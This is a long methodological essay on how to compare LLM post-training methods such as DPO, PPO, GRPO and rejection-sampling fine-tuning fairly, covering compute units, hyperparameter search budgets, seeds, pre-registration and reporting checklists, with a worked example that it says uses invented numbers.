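Developers of released models also have to make these choices, and may explain them only briefly. Starling's published checkpoint came from a run of advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), an online alternative to PPO. In the passage quoted by Interconnects, Starling's developers don't name the score they based this choice on, but they report that PPO-type methods gave comparably strong results once they had found the best hyperparameters.

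Starling's makers tried DPO only in a preliminary experiment, which showed no significant improvement over the starting model. They suggest this is because the starting model had already been through a similar kind of offline training, and they may be right. But a preliminary run judged by its last checkpoint would look the same if the learning rate was too high or performance peaked early in the first epoch, both typical failures of DPO. Starling is evidence that APA can produce a good model, but very weak evidence that DPO could not have produced one from the same starting model.

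According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of two newer models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo, dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Without a penalty, the length of the run has more influence on how far the policy moves. In an RLVR experiment on competition maths, Ackermann and colleagues found that accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps of training without the penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000 it slipped to 14.3%, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. These differences are small enough to be partly noise, but they suggest that the best checkpoint can depend on which questions a team uses to choose it.

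## Which compute and data costs to hold equal

Two methods can have equal budgets by one measure and very unequal ones by another. If PPO and DPO each train for 1,000 optimiser steps, the PPO run usually takes much longer, because PPO also has to generate and score every answer it learns from. A comparison "at equal cost" therefore means little without a stated unit, such as optimiser steps or running time.

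### Units of cost

| Held equal | What stays uncounted | Methods it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser steps | Sampling, scoring and batch size | Online methods, especially those that sample many answers per step |
| Prompts | Answers per prompt and passes through the data | Online methods |
| Sampled responses | Training on each response | Methods that reuse responses for several epochs, and offline methods with a ready-made dataset |
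| Training tokens | Generating answers, including discarded ones | Online methods, and methods that filter heavily |
| GPU-hours | Labels and engineering time | Offline methods, and whichever method has the faster code |
| Reward-model calls | All other compute | DPO and similar methods, which make none |
| Human labels | All compute | Online methods with a learned reward model, which can score unlimited new answers |

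Even two online methods trained for the same number of steps can generate very different numbers of answers. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) trained models on number puzzles with checked answers. With ordinary sampling, only about 26% of each batch carried a learning signal, because in each of the other groups every answer had earned the same reward. Dynamic sampling keeps generating answers until the whole batch carries a signal, which took about four times as many answers per step. A comparison at equal steps doesn't count those extra answers. The difference is probably smaller in RLHF, since a learned reward rarely gives several different answers exactly the same score.

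GPU-hours include the time spent sampling, and they usually favour offline methods. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes DPO as more efficient than PPO in compute, speed and engineering effort. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) measured 730 GPU-hours for PPO and 65 for offline training, on 100,000 samples each. Part of that gap arose because the PPO system had not been fully optimised.

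Online training isn't always slower than offline training. In one synthetic task in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), DPO with fresh samples converged in 0.4 hours, while offline DPO took 1.3 hours to reach the same solution. Needing fewer updates can make up for the time spent sampling. The choice between online methods affects training time less. With learned rewards, *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* reports 14.1 minutes per batch for PPO, 12.9 for GRPO and 12.7 for RLOO.

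The number of reward-model calls is a poor measure of compute when the reward model runs on the team's own GPUs. In *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (2024), scoring a whole preference dataset took 27 minutes, while one epoch of DPO took almost 7 hours. The number of calls becomes important when each call costs money, as with a commercial model acting as judge.

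Human labels are often the scarcest resource in RLHF, so *D2PO* (2024) plots reward against the number of gold preference labels used. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave online and offline methods the same labels. The offline method trained directly on the preference pairs, while the online method used a preference model trained on those pairs. They explicitly left compute out of the comparison and compared policies at equal KL distance. The online method generally performed better at a given distance, and its peak performance was higher on all four datasets.

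The online version used one fixed configuration, while the offline results came from a sweep. Pooling a sweep can lower the typical offline score at each distance, but it also gives offline training more chances to reach a high peak, so the difference in peak scores is stronger evidence than the difference in typical scores. It shows that online training performed better with the same labels, but not that it was a better use of GPU-hours.

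### GRPO against rejection sampling

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) shows how much a cost comparison can depend on the unit used, even within one careful experiment. It compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which samples answers from a model, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on them. GRPO effectively selects its own data, because it gets no signal from prompts whose answers all earn the same reward. Chaudhry therefore asked whether RFT could match GRPO with the same prompts.

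The task was to apply a series of filters and transformations to a range of integers and report one number. A program checked the answer, so this is evidence about RLVR. Both methods trained a 4-billion-parameter model with LoRA on three sets of prompts: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and 73 selected from the mixed set. The selected prompts were those the untrained model solved in one to seven of eight attempts.

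GRPO ran for 300 steps, with 8 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, or 19,200 answers in all. RFT drew 192 answers for each prompt before training began, which is also 19,200 for 100 prompts. The table gives the budget of a single run, and accuracy averaged over three seeds:

| Prompts and method | Responses sampled | Responses trained on | Training tokens | Optimiser steps | Test accuracy |
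|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, RFT | 19,200 | 13,834 | 47.2M | 6,920 | 65.9% |
| Easy, GRPO | 19,200 | 19,200 | 12.4M | 300 | **74.3%** |
| Mixed, RFT | 19,200 | 7,961 | 15.9M | 1,992 | 69.6% |
| Mixed, GRPO | 19,200 | 19,200 | 23.0M | 300 | **78.8%** |
| Curated, RFT | 14,016 | 6,653 | 13.4M | 1,664 | 66.9% |
| Curated, GRPO | 19,200 | 19,200 | 20.6M | 300 | **77.8%** |

On the easy prompts, RFT took 23 times as many steps as GRPO and trained on almost four times as many tokens. On the mixed prompts, it took more steps but trained on fewer tokens. Chaudhry left steps and tokens unequal on purpose, because learning from failed answers is part of what distinguishes GRPO. The number of sampled responses matches only for single runs. All three RFT seeds shared one set of samples, but each GRPO seed drew its own, so GRPO sampled 57,600 answers per prompt set over three seeds.

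To rule out a badly tuned baseline, Chaudhry gave RFT 27 tuning runs and GRPO none. The RFT runs covered three learning rates and three numbers of epochs for each of three prompt sets. All the validation scores were between 57% and 67%, and with 100 validation problems the standard error is almost 5 points, so the sweep is weak evidence about which RFT setting is best. It does make it unlikely that the grid contained a much better one, but two of the selected configurations were at an edge of the grid.

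GRPO led by 8.4 points on the easy prompts, 9.2 on the mixed and 10.9 on the curated. Chaudhry had committed the hypotheses and a success criterion on 7 September 2026 and the predictions on 12 September, a day before the first training run. The criterion required a difference to exceed twice the pooled standard deviation between seeds on the main test and to have the same sign on a harder test. All three differences met it.

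Of the three gaps, only the 10.9-point one was pre-registered. Chaudhry also pre-registered equal sampling budgets for that comparison, but discloses that RFT had 14,016 answers on the curated prompts and GRPO had 19,200. The other two comparisons have equal numbers of answers, but Chaudhry added them after seeing the test results. All three gaps are similar in size, so GRPO's extra answers probably explain little of the 10.9 points.

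Pre-registration was most useful for a prediction that failed. Chaudhry had expected the curated prompts to recover most of GRPO's advantage, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower with them than with the full mixed set. Without a dated prediction, a paper could easily have presented this result as expected. Sampling afresh from the improving model helped more. Three rounds of RFT, added later, recovered 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point advantage.

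Chaudhry lists several limits. The study covers one synthetic task, one base model and three seeds per arm, and its success criterion isn't a formal significance test. Moving the same model to another machine changed its test accuracy by up to 2.3 points, which is close to the size of the smaller effects. RFT trained mostly on easy problems, with only 595 of its 7,961 mixed-set samples from hard prompts. A cap on samples per prompt might have helped it. Single-round RFT barely changed the untrained model's accuracy (67.3%), so the study shows that GRPO beat this RFT recipe, not that it beats filtered fine-tuning in general.

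GRPO's answers were also longer and more often hit the length limit, and answers that were cut off counted as wrong. On the main test, GRPO still leads by 6.0 to 7.8 points when cut-off answers are treated in the way least favourable to it. On the harder test, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers, and Chaudhry draws no conclusions from it. This weakens the success criterion, because half of it depends on the harder test.

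The gap may be a different size with learned rewards, since the two methods might exploit them to different degrees, but the same accounting problem arises.

### What an inherited recipe costs

Chaudhry used no compute to tune GRPO in this study, but this leaves out the compute behind the recipe, which came from *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026). They had trained a closely related model on a similar counting task. Each run took 5 to 12 hours on four A100 GPUs, or 20 to 48 GPU-hours. The 18 runs they report used between 360 and 864 GPU-hours in total, more than Chaudhry's entire study, which ran on faster GPUs.

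Not all of that should count as tuning for GRPO, because the 18 runs varied the training data, not the hyperparameters. But Bauer and colleagues say they also tried several reward formulas and kept the ones that worked best, and the 18 runs don't include those attempts. They list a single learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, for all three tasks, and it is unclear how much they searched before choosing it.

The recipe also didn't fit perfectly. Chaudhry replaced its reward with a right-or-wrong score and had to guess whether the original batch of 8 meant prompts or answers. When the original model was trained on 100 easy counting problems, its validation reward fell from 0.89 at step 150 to 0.59 at step 300, and it finished less accurate than before training. Chaudhry's GRPO runs on easy prompts improved, but they varied more between seeds than any other arm.

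None of this seriously weakens the claim that GRPO beats RFT on this task. GRPO won with less tuning, and a search for GRPO would more likely have widened the gap than closed it. The inherited recipe does matter to the claim that GRPO needs less compute. On the easy prompts, GRPO took 18.5 GPU-hours and RFT took 53.1 including its search, but only a team that already has a working recipe can train with GRPO in 18.5 GPU-hours.

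### Adding the cost of the search

A search makes online methods look more expensive than single runs suggest. Let $g$ be the cost of sampling the answers and $u$ the cost of training on them. An offline method that samples its own data can reuse it in every trial, while an online method has to sample again each time:

$$T_{\text{offline}} = g + nu, \qquad T_{\text{online}} = n(g+u)$$

With $g = 5$ and $u = 1$, one trial takes 6 units with either method. Running 27 trials takes 32 units with the offline method and 162 with the online method.

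DPO on an existing preference dataset doesn't need the 5 units of compute for sampling. If a PPO run takes six times as much compute as a DPO run, 27 trials of each method take 162 units for PPO and 27 for DPO. If both methods get 27 units, PPO gets four trials, or five if the team goes slightly over the limit. By the formula for the median best score, 27 random trials typically reach the 97th percentile of a method's configurations, and four reach only the 84th. At the measured ratio of 11, PPO would get two trials.

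Whether to hold trials or compute equal depends on the claim. Equal trials suit a claim about tuned performance, although the method with more settings may still need more trials. Equal compute suits a claim about performance on a limited budget. A low PPO score after four trials may be the right result for a reader with few GPU-hours but misleading for a large laboratory.

Chaudhry's GPU-hours allow a rough version of this calculation with real runs. The last column is an estimate that assumes eight more GRPO trials at the average cost of the runs that Chaudhry did:

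| Prompt set | RFT without search | RFT with nine trials | GRPO without search | GRPO with nine trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 23.0 | 53.1 | 18.5 | about 60 |
| Mixed | 8.9 | 31.0 | 32.0 | about 104 |
| Curated | 7.8 | 26.3 | 29.4 | about 96 |

On the mixed prompts, the two methods as actually run cost nearly the same. With equal searches GRPO would cost more than three times as much, and with no searches almost four times. (RFT's figures leave out its shared sampling, which Chaudhry counts separately.)

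Other studies from 2026 match GPU-hours directly, all with checked rewards. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) gave every variant of its training method for software agents 48 hours of H100 time. It warns that variants given equal time can complete different numbers of attempts, because some use more GPU time per attempt. Most of its smaller comparisons used one seed.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, went further and capped tokens, optimiser steps and GPU-hours together. Their method, which adjusts GRPO's settings during training, scored 66.1% on held-out tasks, against 64.5% for PB2, a relative of population-based training. Every final run had the same cap of 9.6 GPU-hours, but the cap excluded the search. With the search included, their method used 10.6 GPU-hours per seed and PB2 used 40.7, almost four times as much, because PB2 trains a whole population to produce one model.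 Only 1.3 of the 10.6 GPU-hours went to fitting, calibration and search, so the total may not cover everything it took to develop the method.

Fang and colleagues plot the best test score so far against cumulative GPU-hours, including those spent on the search, so they don't have to choose a single budget. Their agent-led search used between 4,159 and 10,013 GPU-hours per task. A reader with a smaller budget can use the plot to see which approach was ahead at that budget.

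Failed runs are harder to find in published budgets. Chaudhry includes discarded RFT runs and a failed GRPO attempt in a total of 252.7 GPU-hours, but doesn't assign them to either method. In a separate replay benchmark, Hu and colleagues do count failures against the controller responsible. A training interval that breaks the stability condition earns no progress, but the resources it used still count. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026), a study of ways to sample answers, reports that including the exploratory and partial runs missing from its compute table would roughly double the figure.

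### Ceiling and efficiency

Even with all costs counted, the ranking can depend on how large the equal budget is. Khatri and colleagues studied this with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, mostly on maths problems with checked answers. Their curve, introduced above for runs that cross, has a ceiling $A$, a midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ and a steepness $B$. Solving it for compute gives the GPU-hours needed to reach a share $f$ of the total gain:

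$$C_f = C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/B}$$

This formula doesn't include the ceiling, so a method can reach a low ceiling quickly or a high one slowly.

Their own recipe, ScaleRL, shows the difference. The standard version trained an 8-billion-parameter model with 768 answers per batch and a limit of about 14,000 tokens per answer. Its fitted values were $A = 0.610$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$ and $B = 1.92$. Raising the length limit to 32,000 tokens gave 0.645, 11,272 and 1.89, and raising the batch to 2,048 answers gave 0.645, 10,909 and 1.70. The last three columns below follow from the fitted curves if every run starts at a pass rate of 30%, a value assumed here for illustration:

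| Version | Ceiling | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain | At 4,000 GPU-hours | At 16,000 | At 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.0% | 8,000 | **51.9%** | **60.1%** | 61.0% |
| Longer answers | 64.5% | 36,000 | 34.3% | 52.8% | **64.0%** |
| Larger batch | 64.5% | 40,000 | 35.3% | 52.7% | 63.7% |

At 4,000 GPU-hours the standard version is ahead by about 17 points, and it still leads at 16,000. The version with longer answers overtakes it at roughly 35,000. Researchers who stopped the comparison earlier would reject both versions with the higher ceiling, even though all three had the same compute. Few academic teams have the budget for even 4,000 GPU-hours per run, so most published comparisons are mainly about efficiency.

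The fits seem reliable for stable recipes. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted its scores up to 100,000. The choice of formula matters, though, because a power law fitted to the same early data predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, while the run was levelling off near 65%. The error in $A$, estimated from three repeats of the standard version, is about 0.02. The gap between 0.610 and 0.645 exceeds this error, but many differences between recipes do not.

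A component's effect on the ceiling also depends on the rest of the recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version, but made little difference once the other improvements were in place. Likewise, CISPO's ceiling was higher than the DAPO loss's in earlier comparisons, but this advantage largely disappeared in the finished recipe, where the main difference was that DAPO was slower. Two teams could therefore compare the same two losses, disagree about whether the loss affects the ceiling, and both be right about their own set-ups.

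With learned rewards, the nearest equivalent of the ceiling is the peak gold reward, and a long run can train past that peak to a lower gold reward. An RLHF comparison at equal compute should therefore use each method's best checkpoint from within the budget.

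## A protocol for a fair comparison

Suppose a team has eight GPUs for three days and wants to compare DPO with GRPO for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to give helpful answers. Both methods use the same human preference pairs. For GRPO, the team first fits a proxy reward model to these pairs, which takes 8 GPU-hours. Including checkpoint scoring, a DPO run takes 4 GPU-hours and a GRPO run takes 20. All the numbers here are invented.

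### Decisions before the first run

The team starts by writing down its question. It wants to know which method gives the higher win rate to someone who can run 15 trials of each and then trains the winning configuration once. Writing this down first prevents the team from later choosing a definition of "better" that suits the results. The main measure is the win rate against the SFT model's answers. A failed run counts as 50%, because this user would fall back on the SFT model.

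Next, the team gives each method a search space of nine configurations, which combine three learning rates with three strengths of the KL constraint ($\beta$ for DPO, the penalty weight for GRPO). If a best value lies at the edge of its range, the team extends the range in that direction and gives the other method the same number of extra trials. The team dates and publishes these ranges so that it cannot quietly give its favourite method a better search.

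A trial ends early only if its numbers overflow or its output collapses into repetition, so a slow start can't eliminate a good configuration. The team saves ten checkpoints from each run and keeps the one with the highest gold reward on 500 validation prompts. This avoids penalising a method for over-optimising by the last step.

The protocol should also include two short runs with different seeds, which would reveal two problems. Li's data-loading bug made different seeds produce identical runs, and *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes faults that stop training from updating the intended parameters.

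### The search

After nine trials each, GRPO's best validation win rate is 67%, in the middle of its grid. DPO's best is 60%, at its lowest learning rate. A paper that stopped here would report a 7-point lead for GRPO. The extension rule instead gives DPO six more trials, in the first two columns below:

| DPO | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.03$ | 58 | 61 | 58 | 54 | failed |
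| $\beta = 0.1$ | 57 | **64** | 60 | 57 | 52 |
| $\beta = 0.3$ | 54 | 59 | 58 | 56 | 53 |

DPO's best score is now 64%, and all the neighboring settings score lower. GRPO's six extra trials test learning rates between those already tried, and none beats 67%. GRPO's lead has therefore shrunk from 7 points to 3, which means more than half of it came from DPO's original search range.

The team publishes all 30 scores so that readers can work out the result for other budgets. GRPO's scores, in order, are 50, 50, 50, 52, 54, 55, 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64 and 67; the three 50s are failed runs. DPO's 15 trials took 60 GPU-hours, enough for only three GRPO trials. By the unbiased formula for the expected best score, the best of three GRPO trials averages 62.3%, against DPO's 64%. Someone with 60 GPU-hours for the search would therefore probably do better with DPO, even though GRPO leads when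 both methods get the same number of trials.

### New seeds and the final report

The team then retrains both winning configurations with seven new seeds each, enough to detect a 3-point difference if the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points. It tests the new policies on 1,000 unused prompts with a different judge. The new seeds and prompts remove the bias that comes from picking the highest scores, and using a different judge avoids rewarding a policy for suiting the gold reward model.

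*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) requires DPO experiments to treat prompts as repeated measurements of one trained policy, so seven runs tested on 1,000 prompts count as only seven observations of a training method. It also requires equal numbers of preference pairs, DPO steps, generated tokens and judge queries, unless a paper reports a separate comparison adjusted for resource use. A comparison of DPO with GRPO can't meet the requirement for equal numbers, so the team has to report the resources each method used.

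All seven DPO runs finish, averaging 61.8% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Six of the seven GRPO runs finish, averaging 65.5% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and the other collapses.

| How the collapsed run counts | DPO | GRPO | GRPO's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As 50% (the main measure) | 61.8 | 63.3 | 1.5 | −4.2 to 7.2 |
| Left out | 61.8 | 65.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 to 6.0 |

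On the main measure, the comparison is inconclusive. GRPO does better when training succeeds, but the team can't claim that it is better for someone who trains once. One collapse made the scores so variable that detecting a 3-point difference would take roughly 35 seeds per method. The second row is more relevant to someone who would retrain after a collapse, and who would need about 23 GPU-hours on average to get a working GRPO policy. If the team hadn't set a rule in advance, it could have presented the second row as its main result.

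The report also plots gold reward against KL distance from the SFT model, using the same KL estimator for both methods. DPO's best checkpoints are about 14 nats away, and GRPO's are about 31. At 14 nats the two methods have similar gold rewards, so GRPO's advantage comes from moving further from the SFT model. That advantage doesn't help a reader who needs to keep the policy close to it.

The last part of the report is the bill:

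| GPU-hours | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward model | 0 | 8 |
| First nine trials | 36 | 180 |
| Six extra trials | 24 | 120 |
| Seven new seeds | 28 | 140 |
| Total | 88 | 448 |

The total is 536 GPU-hours, or 67 hours on the team's eight GPUs.

### Tuning seeds, test seeds and automated search

The idea of separating tuning from testing is older than RLHF. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) showed in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* how much this separation matters for PPO and other algorithms on control tasks and games. They first varied individual hyperparameters and found that almost all of them mattered. The worst value scored within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases.

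They then searched for PPO settings on Acrobot, a task in which the algorithm swings up a two-jointed arm and a lower score is better. Each search had the compute of ten full runs. DEHB, which combines Hyperband with evolutionary search, found settings that scored 71 on the seed used for tuning, but they averaged 341 on ten unseen seeds. When random search tuned on one seed, its score rose from 78 in tuning to 137 on the unseen seeds. When it tuned on three, the score rose only from 88 to 99. Tuning on more than three seeds generally made the test results worse, apparently because it made the search harder.

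A fourfold loss is unlikely in RLHF, where every run starts from an SFT model that already gives reasonable answers, but the error should be in the same direction. Eimer and colleagues point out that reporting results on tuning seeds for a new method and on test seeds for its baselines can lead to wrong conclusions.

Eimer and colleagues' other main result is that DEHB, an automated search method, matched or beat hand-tuned settings with less than a twelfth as many runs. The hand-tuned settings were for IDAAC, an algorithm for video games, and came from a grid of 810 runs. Eimer and colleagues gave automated searches 16 or 64 runs and tested the chosen settings on ten new seeds. On three games, DEHB had an average rank of 1.7 with 16 runs, against 2.0 for the hand-tuned settings, and 1.0 against 1.3 with 64 runs (1 is the best rank).

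That result depends on the search method. Random search with 64 runs had an average rank of 3.0 on the same games, well behind the hand-tuned settings. DEHB also beat published settings on three robot simulations, but nobody had reported how much tuning went into those settings, so the one-twelfth figure applies only to the games. The saving may also be smaller because the searches tuned across five seeds. If five trainings of one configuration counted as one run, 64 runs would mean 320 trainings.

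### Tests on language models

Several studies from 2026 tested automated search on language models and found mixed gains over simple methods. They mostly measure accuracy on questions with checkable answers, so none shows that a twelfth of the budget would be enough with a learned reward.

*Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* searched over the settings of supervised and reinforcement learning together, for medical questions:

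| Search method | Average accuracy | H200 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One random configuration | 36.2% | 4.5 |
| Random search | 57.3% | 61.7 |
| TPE | 58.8% | 65.2 |
| SMAC | 59.0% | 65.7 |
| BOHB | 59.3% | 98.5 |
| The paper's own method | **59.4%** | 9.5 |

TPE and SMAC use earlier trials to choose the next configuration. Any search was far better than none, but the more sophisticated methods beat random search by only about 2 points. The paper's method used much less compute because it cut every trial short. Shortening trials isn't enough on its own, since random search with shortened trials took 6.2 GPU-hours but reached only 51.0%. The paper's method stayed accurate by also using previous runs on other datasets to guide its search. It took 9.5 GPU-hours, excluding those previous runs.

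In the same study, the configuration with the best record on earlier datasets scored 18.1% on a dataset from a new source, where random configurations averaged 45.2%. A baseline run with inherited defaults can therefore do much worse than one with randomly chosen settings.

Fang and colleagues compared a fixed GRPO recipe, tuned on other tasks, with random search and grid search, each given eight trials. On science questions, the recipe scored 53.2%, grid search 53.0% and random search 55.8%, while the untrained model scored 53.6%. On questions about biomedical papers, the recipe and grid search both scored 39.0% and random search scored 37.6%. With 500 test questions per task, the standard error of each score is about 2.2 points, so neither task shows a clear difference between the approaches.

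In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied population-based training to eight copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with checked answers. The baseline was eight independent runs with fixed settings. Each method had 2,112 GPU-hours, and only validation scores influenced the search.

| Test accuracy | Tuned start, average of eight | Tuned start, best on validation | Poor start, average of eight | Poor start, best on validation |
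|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Population-based training | **77.6%** | **78.1%** | **76.4%** | **76.7%** |

From a well-tuned start, the advantage is 2.2 points by one measure and 0.1 by the other, which shows why the protocol fixes the measure in advance. From a poor start, the advantage is very large, but all eight independent runs kept the same poor settings, which the researchers had picked by hand. That baseline shows how one bad configuration performs with eight seeds, and a random search over eight configurations could have done much better. The 2,112 GPU-hours also exclude the trial runs that produced the tuned start.

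### What reporting standards require

Eimer and colleagues provide a 17-item checklist that covers much of the protocol, including search ranges, the tuning budget, equal budgets for all methods, and lists of tuning and test seeds. It omits failed runs, best values at the edge of a range, and KL distance. The item that checks whether methods with a hyperparameter in common search the same range needs care in RLHF, because a shared range for $\beta$ would handicap either DPO or SimPO. The checklist lets researchers explain why they departed from this rule.

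Conference checklists are less specific. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes the checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, on which researchers confirm that they disclosed training details, error bars and compute. The paper objects that such a checklist "verifies intention, not execution". It also describes REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for research that uses machine learning, which adds items on data leakage and evaluation design, but a researcher could complete either checklist with made-up results.

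EMNLP, a language-processing conference, published the checklists of its accepted papers in 2025. One item combines the experimental set-up, the hyperparameter search and the best hyperparameters, so someone who listed only the final settings might still answer "yes". Another covers whether a result is from a single run, an average or a maximum. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists of 3,214 papers. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or had at most ten words. They found contradictory answers in 15.5% of the main-track checklists, though their abstract gives 6%. Explanations about computational experiments were the best of any category.

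That audit measures how carefully researchers fill in a form. Nobody seems to have published a 2025 or 2026 audit of how often RLHF papers disclose their hyperparameter search. The closest figures are still from Dodge and colleagues, who found that few papers at a 2018 conference reported the number of trials. Such an audit is feasible, since *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) checks 168 papers from another field for several items, including the tuning budget.

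Some conferences have begun to test code as well. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), an AI agent checks whether submitted code reproduces the results its authors say it should. This catches broken code and wrong numbers, but it can't establish that a comparison was fair, because the best of 27 runs can reproduce perfectly from its original seed and still overstate the method's performance.

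### Objections about cost, scale and expertise

The most serious objection is the amount of compute required. The example needs only 536 GPU-hours because its model is small. Fang and colleagues' conventional searches for a 4-billion-parameter model took between 4,543 and 16,846 GPU-hours per task, which most academic groups can't afford.

A group with less compute can make a smaller claim. Five trials and three seeds per method would take about 200 GPU-hours in the example and could still reveal a large difference. Publishing the ranges, the failures and every trial score takes almost no extra compute. The new seeds are the last thing to cut, because without them the group has only the score it selected from the search. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma accepts a single seed when variation within one trial can put limits on the result, as it can for a speed measurement averaged over many prompts.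 A 2-point gain from reinforcement learning doesn't qualify, because most of its uncertainty comes from the training seed.

For the largest models, even two full runs may be too expensive. A laboratory can still choose a method on the best evidence it has, but one run of each method can't show whether a difference in results is due to the method or to chance. The laboratory could run the protocol on smaller models and publish a prediction before the large run.

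Small-scale rankings may not hold for large models, and Li's rankings did change between 3 and 7 billion parameters. However, an unfair comparison at a large scale doesn't solve this problem. The team can limit its claim to the size it tested, or repeat the comparison at a second size with a new search over learning rates. If compute grows in proportion to model size, repeating the whole example on a 0.5-billion-parameter model would add about 180 GPU-hours. Agreement between two small sizes would still be weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

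Researchers also know their own method best, and may find good settings for it in two trials while spending fifteen on poor settings for a rival. Giving both methods the same number of trials doesn't correct for this. It helps to ask the rival's inventors to suggest the search ranges, as Spangher and colleagues did for their algorithm-specific settings. Running the same automated search for both methods also reduces the role of intuition, though someone still has to choose the ranges. The extension rule catches some bad choices, but only for settings in the search.

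### Tuning the baseline harder

A team can use less compute by deliberately favouring the baseline. If GRPO is the new method in the example, the team fixes one GRPO configuration from an earlier project and gives DPO the full 15 trials. It then trains both with seven new seeds. This takes 236 GPU-hours instead of 536, because the team skips the GRPO search. Chaudhry likewise tuned rejection sampling but not GRPO.

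If GRPO still wins, too little tuning of DPO is unlikely to be the reason. The design also reduces the advantage researchers get from knowing their own method, as long as they chose its configuration before seeing any results on this task. The measured lead will usually be smaller than the lead would be if both methods were tuned equally.

If DPO wins or the two methods tie, the team learns much less. The result doesn't show that DPO is better, because GRPO may only need tuning. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026) warns that a non-significant difference is not evidence that two methods are equally good. That study, on language models for graph data, gave simple baselines 50 trials each and compared them with newer methods' published scores instead of retraining those methods. This takes even less compute, but it requires identical test data, and the published scores may be the best of several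 runs.

Comparisons need stronger baselines than many published papers have used. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes work by Chandak and colleagues, who re-examined seven papers that credited reinforcement learning with better reasoning and found that they had substantially underreported the models' scores before training. It also cites a review that found weak baselines in 60 of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves certain physics equations faster than standard numerical methods.

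Extra trials can't fix a baseline whose search range leaves out the good settings. In the example, 50 trials of DPO at learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and above would probably still have missed the best learning rate. The design also can't support a claim that the new method needs less tuning, because the new method's single configuration came from an earlier search.
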